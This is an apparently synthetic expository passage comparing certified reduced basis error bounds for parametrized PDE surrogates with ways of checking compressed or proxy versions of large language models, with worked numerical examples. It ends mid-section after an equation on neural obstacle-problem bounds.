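# Can error bounds from reduced basis methods certify a cheap surrogate of a large AI model?

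## Surrogates, full models and kinds of guarantee

A surrogate is a model that stands in for one that takes more computation to run. Engineers use surrogates when a detailed simulation takes too long to run on every case that matters. They run the simulation on some cases, check the surrogate against it there, and rely on the surrogate for the rest. Developers of artificial intelligence do much the same with large neural networks, which take a great deal of computation to train, run and test. The difficulty in both fields is that people need to trust the surrogate on inputs where they haven't checked it.

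For some simulations based on differential equations, the reduced basis method produces a surrogate with a guaranteed bound on its error. The computer calculates a new bound for each input without running the full simulation.

In this report, the full model is the computationally demanding system whose behaviour people want to know, whether a detailed simulation or a large AI model. The surrogate is anything people use in its place that needs less computation. The tested regime is the set or distribution of inputs on which people have compared the two.

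### A heated plate and a compressed language model

*Certified Reduced Basis Methods for Parametrized Partial Differential Equations* (Hesthaven, Rozza and Stamm, 2015) uses a small heat problem as its running example. Heat enters a square plate through its bottom edge. The top edge stays at a fixed temperature and the sides let no heat through. A disc in the middle is made of a different material, whose conductivity can range from a tenth to ten times that of its surroundings. The inputs are this conductivity and the strength of the heat flow, and the output is the average temperature along the bottom edge.

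The full model here is a finite element simulation, which divides the plate into 812 small pieces and solves for the temperature in all of them at once. The surrogate represents the temperature field as a weighted sum of a few ready-made patterns (five, in one comparison) and solves only for the weights. Hesthaven and colleagues picked the patterns by searching 1,000 sampled pairs of conductivity and heat flow. Those 1,000 pairs are the tested regime, and almost every pair a user might enter lies between them.

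With two inputs, 1,000 points cover the input space well. Hesthaven and colleagues sample 7,500 points in a second example, a loaded elastic block with 11 inputs, but a regular grid with only three values per input would need 177,147. They accept that large parts of such an input space may remain unexplored.

For a language model, the most common surrogate is a compressed copy. Quantization, for example, stores each of the network's weights with fewer bits. The original is the full model, and the tested regime is usually a set of benchmark questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 published comparisons, each pairing a compressed model with its original on one test. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. The median share of questions that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right was 12 per cent, about five times as much,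 because changes in opposite directions cancel in the score. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. These counts understate disagreement, since two different wrong answers count as no change.

The plate's inputs are two numbers with known ranges, whereas a language model accepts any text, so nobody can lay a grid over its inputs, and benchmark questions need not resemble what users will type. Engineers face a milder form of this mismatch when they compare simulations with experiments. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, distinguish the validation domain, where experiments exist, from the application domain, where people will use the simulation, and note that the two generally do not coincide.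 In their worked example, a simulation of nozzle thrust is off by 23 to 29 newtons at pressures between 1 and 3 megapascals. They fit a straight line to these errors, extend it to 6 megapascals, where it gives 35.6 newtons, and add 9.7 newtons for statistical uncertainty. The total of 45.3 newtons is a sensible allowance, but it assumes that the errors continue to follow a straight line at pressures where nobody has measured them.

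### Four things called a proxy

AI developers use "proxy" for a large model in at least four senses. One is a copy derived from the model itself, either by compression or by distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the larger one's outputs. Another is a smaller model of the same family, trained separately on a similar recipe. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used models of 60 million to 750 million parameters to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best model at 1 billion parameters. The ranking of the collections has to carry over from the small models to the large one, but the models' answers need not match.

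A proxy can also be a shortened test, which asks the full model fewer questions, or a statistical predictor of scores. One such predictor is a scaling law, a curve fitted to the results of small models and extended to a large one. Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from much smaller models, with errors of around 2 to 3 per cent on four of their tests. They caution that small-scale results are not always reliable, because on some benchmarks models do better than chance only after training with a large amount of computation.

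What a guarantee could cover depends on which of these is used. A compressed copy or a smaller model answers individual inputs, so a guarantee could cover how far each answer is from the full model's. A shortened test or a fitted curve gives only an estimated score, and the error in that score applies to the whole test, so it can't support a claim about any particular answer. In this report, "proxy evaluation" means any test that uses less computation, by using fewer items or a smaller model, and from which people infer how the full AI model would perform.

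### What a guarantee covers

Here $f(x)$ is the full model's answer to an input $x$, $g(x)$ is the surrogate's answer, and $d$ is the distance between two answers. For the plate, $d$ is a difference in temperature. For a multiple-choice question, $d$ can be 0 when the answers agree and 1 when they do not.

A pointwise guarantee concerns the input in hand:

$$d\big(f(x), g(x)\big) \le \Delta(x),$$

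where $\Delta(x)$ is a number that the user can compute for that $x$. A regional guarantee fixes one limit $\varepsilon$ for a whole set $R$ of inputs:

$$d\big(f(x), g(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } R.$$

An average guarantee limits the mean error, or the disagreement rate, over inputs drawn from a stated distribution $D$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x) \neq g(x)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

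People usually establish an average guarantee from a random sample, so it also carries a confidence level, such as 95 per cent.

A regional guarantee implies a pointwise guarantee for each input in the region and an average guarantee for any distribution confined to it. An average guarantee implies neither a regional nor a pointwise one. If a compressed model disagrees with its original on 1 per cent of inputs, about 10,000 out of a million queries will get a different answer, with no indication of which ones. A user whose queries all come from a small, unusual part of the distribution could get different answers to almost all of them.

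The reduced basis bound $\Delta(x)$ is pointwise. Its formula holds for every input $x$ in the permitted range, sampled or not, but its value is unknown until $x$ is given. Hesthaven and colleagues state explicitly that building the surrogate controls the error only at the sampled points, while the bound covers any new one. If $\Delta(x)$ is too large, the user knows before acting on the surrogate's answer and can run the full simulation for that input.

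Compressed language models often come with no guarantee that they match the original. Singh audited 16 published claims of such a match. None of the publishers had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, and ten of the claims gave no number. Failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence, because the test may be too small to detect one. Singh calculates that certifying accuracy to within 2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, typically takes at least 2,164 questions. Passing such a test would still give only an average guarantee about the net score, not about individual answers.

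### Bounds and indicators

An a-posteriori error bound is a guaranteed upper limit on a surrogate's error, computed from the surrogate's answer without running the full model. An error indicator is a number that tends to rise with the error but does not guarantee a limit on it. Hesthaven and colleagues write that indicators may suffice "for adaptivity, but not for reliability", meaning that they can show where to refine a surrogate but cannot guarantee the accuracy of its output.

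The word "estimator" can mean either a proven error bound or an indicator without such a proof. Engineers often use it for a proven bound, and *Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (2025) counts a reduced model as "certified" if an a-posteriori error estimator exists for it. An estimator is a bound only if someone has proved that it never falls below the error.

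An error bound needs more than a proof to be useful. *Model order reduction and sensitivity analysis for complex heat transfer simulations* (2024), a study of heat flow in the human eye, also requires its bound to stay close to the true error and to need an amount of computation that does not grow with the size of the full model. Closeness is measured by the effectivity, which is the bound divided by the true error. An effectivity of 1 is perfect, and a large one means the bound is loose.

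Loose bounds are the main reason people turn to indicators. *Adaptive Reduced Order Modelling of Discrete-Time Systems with Input-Output Dead Time* (2025) compares the two directly. An established bound overestimated the error substantially, and more so as the surrogate grew. The new estimator mostly overestimated it by only 2 to 6 decibels, but is not formally an upper bound. The comparison also showed that a bound is reliable only if its derivation is correct. In one scenario, the established bound as originally stated fell below the actual error, and only a corrected version stayed above it.

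The same trade-off appears with language models. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often compression changes the token (word or word fragment) that a model ranks first. Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, this flip rate nearly equalled the total variation, $\mathrm{TV}$, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the text. The ratio had a median of 1.05, and 95 per cent of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. What Felicio could prove is weaker. For every $h > 0$,

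$$\text{flip rate} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{h},$$

where $F(h)$ is the share of positions at which the original model's two leading candidates differ by less than $h$ in probability. No copy broke this bound, but the median copy reached only 16 per cent of it, an effectivity of about six. The tight ratio is an empirical regularity that Felicio can explain but not guarantee, and on computer code one new model had a median ratio of 0.91. Even the proved inequality is not an a-posteriori bound in the sense used here, because computing the total variation requires running both models on the same text.

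Computing an indicator for a single input does not make it an error bound. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) measures the disagreement between quantized copies on each question, where others average it over a benchmark, and uses it to decide whether to trust a single answer. This disagreement does not give a guaranteed bound on the error in that answer.

One more distinction concerns timing. An a-priori bound is available before the surrogate has answered anything. For problems like the heated plate, a classical result known as Céa's lemma gives

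$$\|u - u_{\mathrm{rb}}\| \le \left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\right) \inf_{v} \|u - v\|,$$

where $u$ is the exact solution, $u_{\mathrm{rb}}$ is the surrogate's answer, $v$ ranges over everything the surrogate's patterns can produce, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants of the equation. The surrogate is thus never much worse than the best combination of its patterns, provided $\gamma/\alpha$ is moderate. But nobody can evaluate the right-hand side without knowing $u$. A related theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, the error shrinks exponentially as the number of patterns grows, without supplying the constants. Results like these help an engineer decide whether the method is worth trying. To put a number on one particular answer takes an a-posteriori bound, built from the residual: what is left over when the surrogate's answer goes into the equation that the full model solves.

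### Close to the full model, and right

Even the tightest of these bounds measures only the distance to the full model. The total error has two parts:

$$\|\text{reality} - \text{surrogate}\| \le \|\text{reality} - \text{full model}\| + \|\text{full model} - \text{surrogate}\|.$$

A certificate for the surrogate bounds the second term. Specialists in reduced basis methods call the full model the "truth" and assume its error is small. If that assumption fails, as Hesthaven and colleagues point out, the surrogate converges to a poor solution.

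Engineers check the first term separately, in two steps called verification and validation. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, summarizes verification as "did we solve the equations right?" and validation as "did we solve the right equations?"

The Sleipner A platform failed on both counts. On 23 August 1991 its concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord during a deep-immersion test, with a total loss of about $700 million. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) traces the failure to a wall for which the designers' finite element analysis had seriously underestimated the shear force. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, puts the shortfall at 47 per cent and attributes it to an inaccurate approximation of the equations. The formulas for the wall's strength were also wrong. They predicted failure under 120 metres of water, but the wall gave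 way at about 65. The designers had used this software to check several thousand locations under several hundred loads each, the kind of repetitive work for which a surrogate is useful. A surrogate with zero error relative to the finite element analysis would have returned the same low shear force at that wall, and its certificate would still have been valid.

An AI surrogate that departs from the full model can be less accurate or slightly more accurate, and the flip rate does not distinguish the two cases. Felicio compared two ways of pruning a language model, which means deleting some of its weights. At nearly the same flip rate on a set of school mathematics problems, one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. A bound on the gap between the surrogate and the full model is also no evidence that either is safe, because a perfect copy of a model that gives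 dangerous instructions on request gives them too.

Is there an equivalent, for a large neural network, of the a-posteriori error bound for the heated plate? Here the full model is a large AI model, and the surrogate is a compressed copy, a smaller model or a short evaluation. Can anyone compute an upper limit on the gap between them without running the full model on the new input? If so, does the limit hold for that input, throughout a region, or only on average over a stated distribution, and is it tight enough to act on? If not, how much can agreement on tested inputs justify?

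## How the reduced basis method bounds its own error

For the heated plate, the bound $\Delta$ limits how far the approximate temperature field can be from the full solution, even though nobody has computed the full solution. This is possible because the equation that defines the full solution is known. Substituting the approximation into that equation gives a residual, which takes much less work to calculate than solving for thousands of unknowns. The stability constant then converts the size of the residual into a limit on the error.

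### Building the surrogate from a few full solutions

Once an engineer has divided the plate into small pieces, the heat problem becomes a system of linear equations,

$$A(\mu)\,u(\mu) = f.$$

The input $\mu$ (the $x$ of the earlier definitions) might be the conductivity of the disc. The vector $u$ lists the unknowns, here the temperatures at the corners of the pieces. The vector $f$ describes the heat flowing in, and the square matrix $A(\mu)$ describes how heat passes between neighbouring points. Real systems can be large. In *Reduced basis approximation and a posteriori error estimation*, Rozza, Huynh and Patera compute the deformation of a three-dimensional elastic block with 26,952 unknowns.

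The method begins by solving the full system at a small number $N$ of inputs. Engineers call the solutions snapshots. At any other input, the surrogate's answer is a weighted sum of the snapshots $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$:

$$u_{\mathrm{rb}}(\mu) = c_1(\mu)\,\xi_1 + \dots + c_N(\mu)\,\xi_N.$$

Only the weights change with $\mu$. In practice the software first replaces the snapshots with perpendicular vectors that span the same space, because nearly parallel snapshots make the calculation sensitive to rounding.

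A few snapshots can be enough because the solutions occupy very little of the space available to them. Each solution is a vector with 26,952 entries, but as one input varies, the solutions trace a single curve. If the curve is smooth, a few points on it span a low-dimensional space that lies close to the whole curve. With several inputs, the solutions form a surface of correspondingly low dimension. In some problems, no low-dimensional space lies close to all the solutions, and the method needs so many snapshots that it saves no computation.

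It remains to find the weights. There are only $N$ of them, and the full system has thousands of equations, so in general no choice of weights satisfies every equation. The method uses Galerkin projection, which asks only that the residual be perpendicular to every snapshot:

$$\xi_i \cdot \big(f - A(\mu)\,u_{\mathrm{rb}}(\mu)\big) = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N.$$

These are $N$ equations for $N$ weights. If $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the snapshots, the equations are $V^{T}A(\mu)V\,c = V^{T}f$, a five-by-five system for a plate with five patterns. At an input where the engineer took a snapshot, the surrogate reproduces the full solution exactly. Elsewhere, projection chooses the weights that minimize $e \cdot A(\mu)e$, where $e$ is the error, provided that $A(\mu)$ is symmetric and positive definite. Positive definite means that $v \cdot A(\mu)v$ is positive for every non-zero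 vector $v$.

All of this fits on a page when the full model has two unknowns and one input. Take

$$A(\mu) = \begin{pmatrix} 2+\mu & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu \ge 0.$$

At $\mu = 0$ the solution is $(1, 1)$, since each row gives $2 - 1 = 1$. Let this be the only snapshot. The surrogate's answer is then $c\,(1,1)$ for every input, and projection reduces the two equations to one:

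$$(2+\mu)\,c = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{2}{2+\mu}.$$

At $\mu = 1$ the surrogate gives $(2/3, 2/3)$, while the full model gives $(3/5, 4/5)$. Some error is unavoidable because the surrogate's two entries are always equal. The error vector is $(-1/15, 2/15)$, with length 0.149. This is still smaller than the error of 0.447 from reusing the snapshot $(1,1)$ without projection.

### From residual to error

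Write $e = u - u_{\mathrm{rb}}$ for the error and $r = f - A u_{\mathrm{rb}}$ for the residual, leaving out the $\mu$. Since $f = Au$,

$$r = Au - Au_{\mathrm{rb}} = A(u - u_{\mathrm{rb}}) = Ae.$$

The error $e$ therefore satisfies the same kind of equation as the solution, with the residual $r$ in place of $f$. Solving $Ae = r$ would give the error exactly but take as much work as running the full model, so the method only bounds the length of $e$, which is far easier.

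Let the stability constant $\alpha$ be the smallest factor by which $A$ can multiply the length of a vector, so that $\|Av\| \ge \alpha\|v\|$ for every $v$. For a symmetric positive definite matrix, $\alpha$ is the smallest eigenvalue. Putting the error in place of $v$ gives $\alpha\|e\| \le \|Ae\| = \|r\|$, and therefore

$$\|e\| \le \frac{\|r\|}{\alpha} = \Delta.$$

The stability constant $\alpha$ depends only on the equation, while the residual also depends on the surrogate's answer. If $\alpha$ is small, $A$ shrinks vectors strongly in some direction, and a large error in that direction leaves only a small residual. Dividing by $\alpha$ allows for this worst case. Any positive lower bound on $\alpha$ can replace it in the formula, though this makes the error bound looser. In practice, engineers need such a lower bound because computing $\alpha$ itself at each new input would require the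 full matrix. Lassila, Manzoni and Rozza, in *On the approximation of stability factors for general parametrized partial differential equations*, add that a positive lower bound confirms that the problem has a stable solution at that input.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the surrogate found its answer. Projection makes the answer accurate, but the bound is valid without it. If an engineer instead reuses the snapshot $(1,1)$ at $\mu = 1$, the residual is $(-1, 0)$ and the bound is 0.724, which is above the true error of 0.447. An answer from an old table, a guess or a neural network would also get a valid bound, provided that someone could substitute it into the equation.

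The same equation limits how loose the bound can be. Let the continuity constant $\gamma$ be the largest factor by which $A$ can multiply a vector's length. Then $\|r\| = \|Ae\| \le \gamma\|e\|$. Dividing the bound by the true error gives the effectivity:

$$1 \le \frac{\Delta}{\|e\|} \le \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

If the engineer has only a lower bound $\alpha_{\mathrm{LB}}$, the ratio of the error bound to the true error is at most $\gamma/\alpha_{\mathrm{LB}}$. This limit does not depend on the number of snapshots, so the error bound must shrink roughly in step with the error as the surrogate improves.

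The usefulness of the bound depends on how length is defined. With the ordinary Euclidean length, $\gamma/\alpha$ for the plate's matrix would grow without limit as the engineer refined the mesh, and the bound would become useless on the fine meshes that make the full model accurate. Specialists avoid this by choosing a definition of length, called a norm, that suits the equation. Hesthaven and colleagues measure differences in the plate's temperature through their gradients. In that norm, $\gamma$ is at most the larger of 1 and the disc's relative conductivity, and $\alpha$ is at least the smaller of the two. The conductivity ranges from 0.1 to 10, so $\gamma/\alpha$ never exceeds 10, whatever the mesh. The residual needs a matching norm, which involves one matrix that is the same for every input.

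### The example at three inputs

Euclidean length is good enough for the two-by-two system. Its residual at a general input is

$$r(\mu) = \frac{\mu}{2+\mu}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|r(\mu)\| = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\mu}{2+\mu}.$$

The two entries add up to zero, as they must if the residual is perpendicular to $(1,1)$. At $\mu = 1$ the residual has length 0.471. The eigenvalues of $A(1)$ are 1.382 and 3.618, so $\alpha = 1.382$, $\gamma = 3.618$ and the bound is $0.471/1.382 = 0.341$. The true error is 0.149, so the effectivity is 2.29, below the theoretical limit of $3.618/1.382 = 2.62$.

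An engineer can bound the error without computing eigenvalues at every input. The smallest eigenvalue at $\mu = 0$ is 1, and adding a positive number to a diagonal entry of a symmetric matrix never lowers its smallest eigenvalue. So $\alpha \ge 1$ for every $\mu \ge 0$, and the length of the residual is itself a bound on the error.

| $\mu$ | Full model | Surrogate | Length of residual | True error | Bound with exact $\alpha$ | Bound with $\alpha \ge 1$ |
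|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.800) | (0.667, 0.667) | 0.471 | 0.149 | 0.341 | 0.471 |
| 10 | (0.130, 0.565) | (0.167, 0.167) | 1.18 | 0.400 | 0.620 | 1.18 |

At $\mu = 10$ the surrogate's error is 0.400, which is 69 per cent of the length of the true solution. A user who sees only the surrogate's answer, a vector of length 0.236, can tell not to trust it because the error bound is 1.18, five times that length. The bound is about three times the actual error, but the user would still be right to add a snapshot or run the full model.

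A test at $\mu = 0$ would have revealed none of this, since the surrogate and full model agree perfectly there. They would also agree there if the matrix had been $(1+\mu)A(0)$, which gives the same snapshot, $(1,1)$. In that case the true solution would be $(1,1)/(1+\mu)$, a multiple of the snapshot, so the surrogate would be exact at every input. The test therefore can't distinguish the two problems, although the surrogate's error at $\mu = 10$ is 0.400 in the original problem and zero in the second. The residual at $\mu = 10$ does distinguish them, because calculating it uses the matrix at that input, and this doesn't require solving the equation there.

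The residual in this example has a simple formula, and its length increases steadily with $\mu$. The error is therefore at most 1.18 for every input between 0 and 10, which is a regional guarantee. Real problems rarely have a formula that we can inspect this way, so engineers compute the bound separately at each input.

### Output bounds

Engineers often want a single number, such as an average temperature, more than the whole solution. An output is called compliant if it has the form $s = f \cdot u$ and $A$ is symmetric and positive definite. The plate's output is compliant because it concerns the same edge where the heat enters.

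The surrogate's output is $s_{\mathrm{rb}} = f \cdot u_{\mathrm{rb}}$, so its error is $f \cdot e$. Since $f = Au$ and $A$ is symmetric, $f \cdot e = u \cdot Ae = u \cdot r$. Projection has made the residual perpendicular to every snapshot, and hence to $u_{\mathrm{rb}}$, so subtracting $u_{\mathrm{rb}} \cdot r$ changes nothing:

$$s - s_{\mathrm{rb}} = u \cdot r = (u - u_{\mathrm{rb}}) \cdot r = e \cdot r = e \cdot Ae.$$

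The last expression is never negative, so the surrogate never overstates the output. The product $e \cdot r$ is also no larger than $\|e\|\,\|r\|$, and $\|e\|$ is at most $\|r\|/\alpha$. Together these give

$$0 \le s - s_{\mathrm{rb}} \le \frac{\|r\|^2}{\alpha}.$$

The output bound now scales with the square of the residual, so if a better set of snapshots makes the residual ten times smaller, the bound becomes a hundred times smaller. Its effectivity is again at most $\gamma/\alpha$.

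In the two-by-two example at $\mu = 1$, the surrogate's output is $4/3$, or 1.333, and the bound is $0.222/1.382 = 0.161$, so the true output, which is 1.4, must lie between 1.333 and 1.494. At $\mu = 10$ the residual is longer than 1, so squaring it loosens the bound. The surrogate's output is 0.333, the true output is 0.696, and with $\alpha \ge 1$ the bound on the difference is 1.39. Squaring helps once the residual is small. Rozza and colleagues study a square plate of nine blocks, eight of which have adjustable conductivities. With about 40 snapshots, the relative error is at most 1 per cent in the energy norm (the square root of $e \cdot Ae$), so the relative error of the output is at most 0.01 per cent.

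Many useful outputs are not compliant. *Reliable Real-Time Solution of Parametrized Partial Differential Equations* (Prud'homme, Rovas and colleagues, 2002) analyses a truss loaded at its tip. The average deflection at the tip is a compliant output because the force acts there, but the stress at the section most likely to fail is not. For an output $\ell \cdot u$ where $\ell$ is not the load vector, the simplest error bound is $\|\ell\|\,\|r\|/\alpha$, which is proportional to $\|r\|$ instead of $\|r\|^2$.

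A second surrogate can restore the fast convergence. Let $z$ solve the dual problem $A^{T}z = \ell$. The output error is then $\ell \cdot e = z \cdot Ae = z \cdot r$. If a surrogate for the dual problem supplies an approximation $z_{\mathrm{rb}}$, the engineer can add the correction $z_{\mathrm{rb}} \cdot r$ to the original output. What remains is $(z - z_{\mathrm{rb}}) \cdot r$, and it is at most

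$$\frac{\|\ell - A^{T}z_{\mathrm{rb}}\|\,\|r\|}{\alpha}.$$

The numerator is a product of two residuals, and both shrink as the surrogates improve. For this, the engineer has to compute a second set of snapshots.

The reduced basis surrogate approximates thousands of temperatures even when only one output number is needed. A simpler method is to run the full model at several inputs and draw a smooth curve through the outputs. Rozza and colleagues tested this with a single varying conductivity, and a well-chosen polynomial curve was more accurate than the reduced basis surrogate and took less computation to evaluate. With several inputs, good curves become hard to construct. A rigorous and tight bound on a curve's error is also hard to obtain, because the curve supplies no temperature field to substitute into the equation and so has no residual of this kind. The reduced basis surrogate is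 worth using partly because it does supply a temperature field, which lets a computer check its answer.

### Calculating the bound without full-size work

The calculation so far takes less work than solving the full system, but the work still grows with the number of unknowns, which the surrogate is supposed to avoid. Finding the weights requires the small matrix $V^{T}A(\mu)V$, and the obvious way to get it is to assemble the full matrix $A(\mu)$ first. Calculating the residual directly means multiplying a full-size matrix by a full-size vector.

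The solution relies on a property that specialists call affine parameter dependence. It means that the matrix is a short sum of fixed matrices with weights that depend on the input:

$$A(\mu) = \theta_1(\mu)A_1 + \dots + \theta_Q(\mu)A_Q.$$

For the plate with a disc, $Q = 2$. One matrix describes the disc and is weighted by the disc's conductivity, and the other describes the surrounding material and has weight 1. When a problem doesn't have this form, engineers often approximate it by one that does.

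Such a sum lets the computer split the work into two stages. In the offline stage, which happens once, it solves for the snapshots and then calculates the small matrices $V^{T}A_qV$. In the online stage, which happens for each new input, it adds these matrices using the weights for that input and solves for $c$, without using any full-size matrix.

The residual needs one more step. Substituting the sum into its definition gives

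$$r(\mu) = f - \sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \theta_q(\mu)\,c_n(\mu)\,A_q\xi_n.$$

This is a weighted sum of $1 + QN$ vectors, $f$ and all the products $A_q\xi_n$, none of which depends on the input. Its squared length depends only on the weights and the dot products between the vectors, so the computer calculates the dot products offline and stores them in a table with $1 + QN$ rows and columns. Online, it combines the stored numbers with the current weights to get the exact length of the sum without forming the sum itself, a vector with thousands of entries.

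The two-by-two system shows the arithmetic. Its matrix is $A_0 + \mu A_1$, where $A_0 = A(0)$ and $A_1$ has a single 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The fixed vectors are $f = (1,1)$, $A_0\xi = (1,1)$ and $A_1\xi = (1,0)$, with weights $1$, $-c$ and $-\mu c$. Their dot products are all 1 or 2, and the squared length of the residual is

$$\|r\|^2 = 2 + 2c^2 + \mu^2c^2 - 4c - 2\mu c + 2\mu c^2.$$

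At $\mu = 1$ and $c = 2/3$ this equals $2/9$, whose square root is about 0.471. Six stored numbers are enough to compute it, even for vectors with a million entries.

The online work for the bound grows as $Q^2N^2$, which doesn't depend on the size of the full model but is not negligible. For the loaded elastic block with 11 inputs, Hesthaven and colleagues use nine fixed matrices, three load vectors and 53 patterns. The residual is then a sum of 480 vectors, and the table has 230,400 entries. This work can take up much of the time saved when a problem depends on its inputs in a complicated way or needs many snapshots. The stability constant also has to be computed without the full matrix, which requires a separate method.

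Since the online work doesn't depend on the mesh, Rozza and colleagues recommend a conservatively fine mesh for the full model. A finer mesh lengthens the offline stage but doesn't slow later queries, and it reduces the part of the total error that the certificate does not cover.

### Tightness and speed in practice

Hesthaven and colleagues measured the effectivity of their bounds in the energy norm on 1,000 test inputs. In this norm, the bound is $\|r\|/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and its effectivity is at most $\sqrt{\gamma/\alpha}$. For the heated plate, the bound averaged 0.36 with one pattern and fell below one millionth with four. On average, it was between 1.2 and 1.7 times the true error. For the elastic block, with between 5 and 20 patterns, the bound was between 1.2 and 1.4 times the true error on average, and at most 6.2 times.

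With up to three patterns, the largest effectivity for the plate was 2.4, but with four it was 20.2, well above the limit of about 3.2 implied by the lower bound on $\alpha$ given above. Rounding is a likely cause. In the formula for $\|r\|^2$, positive and negative terms almost cancel when the surrogate is nearly exact. A computer that carries 16 digits can then get the squared length right to about 16 decimal places, but the length itself only to about eight. At inputs where the true error is smaller than that, the calculated bound no longer tracks it. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so a bound that small is less reliable than a larger one.

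Varying more quantities over a wider range makes the bound looser. In the nine-block plate, each of eight blocks can have a conductivity from a tenth to ten times that of the ninth, so $\gamma/\alpha$ can reach 100. With 10 to 50 snapshots, Rozza and colleagues found that the output bound was between 7 and 14 times the true error on average, and up to 73 times at the worst test input. They consider the theoretical limit of 100 fairly realistic. But every ten extra snapshots made the largest output bound 11 to 13 times smaller, so even a bound 73 times too large requires fewer than 20 more snapshots than a perfect bound would.

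An engineer can use the bound during a calculation, for example when studying a cracked elastic plate. The goal is to estimate the energy release rate, the energy that becomes available per unit of crack growth, which helps to predict whether the crack will spread. Rozza and colleagues compute a compliant output at two crack lengths that differ by 0.01, subtract, and divide by 0.01. The errors in the two outputs may add up, and the division magnifies them a hundredfold, so the bound on the energy release rate is a hundred times the sum of the two output bounds. The error bars were too wide with 15 snapshots but much narrower with 30. The engineer can see this without running the full model, and can keep adding snapshots from a stored set until the error bars are narrow enough for the decision.

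For the three-dimensional elastic block, which has four inputs, the surrogate needed 22 snapshots to match the accuracy of the full model with 26,952 unknowns. Computing the output and its bound took about one five-hundredth of the time of a full run, and the bound accounted for roughly 70 per cent of that time. On a coarser mesh with 6,315 unknowns, the surrogate was only about 50 times faster than the full model. Rozza and colleagues think the factor of 500 is probably too optimistic, since a better solver would have made the full model faster. The offline stage took as long as 54 full runs, so running the full model is faster for anyone who needs fewer results than that.

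### Origins of the method

The reduced basis method used surrogates made from snapshots before it had error bounds. Prud'homme and colleagues trace the method to work on nonlinear structures in the late 1970s. At that time, engineers usually took their snapshots close to one particular input, the theory covered only a small neighbourhood of that input, and the computational savings were often modest. Error estimation received little attention, and Rozza and colleagues note that predictions "far" from any snapshot could not necessarily be trusted.

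A group around Anthony Patera at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Yvon Maday in Paris developed the certified version of the method. *Output bounds for reduced-order approximations of elliptic partial differential equations* (Machiels, Maday and Patera, 2001) presented rigorous lower and upper bounds for outputs. A year later, Prud'homme and colleagues combined rigorous error bounds with snapshots spread over the whole range of inputs and a division into offline and online stages, which they note had been used before. They reported that this reduced computation by a factor of at least 10, typically 100 and often 1,000 or more. For the truss, at one representative input, the output error fell from 3 per cent with 10 snapshots to about one part in a million with 80, while the bound stayed at about twice the error.

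Maday, Patera and Turinici (2002), in *Global a priori convergence theory for reduced-basis approximations*, gave a theoretical reason for such rapid progress. For problems of the form $A_0 + \mu A_1$, as in the two-by-two example, they proved that with suitably spaced snapshots the error falls exponentially in the number of snapshots, uniformly over the range of $\mu$. Widening the range slows the convergence only logarithmically.

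The first bounds relied on a simpler operator in place of $A(\mu)$. In *A posteriori error estimation for reduced-basis approximation*, Veroy, Rovas and Patera (2002) report that the effectivity was close to 1 for some problems, but for others a suitable operator could not be found or the bound was unacceptably loose. To fix this, they approximated how the inverse of $A(\mu)$ varies with the input, which tightened the bounds and kept the online work small.

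## What the bound depends on

The heated plate is a favourable case. Engineers know its equation exactly, and the equation is linear and does not involve time. Heat conduction stays stable at every permitted conductivity, and a few patterns reproduce the temperature field well. If a problem lacks one of these properties, its error bound may be loose or take a lot of computation, or there may be no bound.

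### An equation to check against

The residual bound is valid no matter what method produced the answer, so it also applies to neural networks that solve differential equations. These networks come with no guarantee of their own. Developers usually train a "physics-informed" network to make the residual small at sampled points, which doesn't limit the error between them.

*A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) treats the network as a black box, regardless of how it was trained. The paper bounds the network's error from above by $\|r\|/\alpha$, as in the reduced basis method, and from below by $\|r\|/\gamma$.

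The residual has to be measured in a norm that matches the equation, and the usual training loss uses a different one. Suppose a rod of length 1 obeys $-u'' = f$, with $u = 0$ at both ends, and the network's error is a ripple $\varepsilon \sin(k\pi x)$. The root-mean-square residual is then $k\pi$ times the root-mean-square gradient of the error. A bound on the gradient error computed from this residual must hold for the smoothest ripple, $k = 1$, so it divides the residual by $\pi$. For $k = 10$ that bound is ten times too large. The matching norm gives the exact size of the gradient error for every $k$, but computing it means solving another equation over the whole domain. On a complicated shape, Ernst and colleagues avoid this by extending the residual to a surrounding box for the upper bound and restricting it to a simple shape inside for the lower bound, since fast solvers exist for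 both.

Damircheli (2026), in *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems*, worked out such bounds for a harder class of equations, in which the solution must never drop below a given "obstacle". Melting is one example. The network supplies a temperature, a heat flux and a reaction term that acts only where the solution touches the obstacle. Damircheli first raises the temperature to the obstacle wherever it falls below, and then proves that

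$$\|\text{flux error}\|^2 \le S^2 + I^2 + 2\rho_c^2 + \frac{c_F^2}{\alpha}R^2.$$

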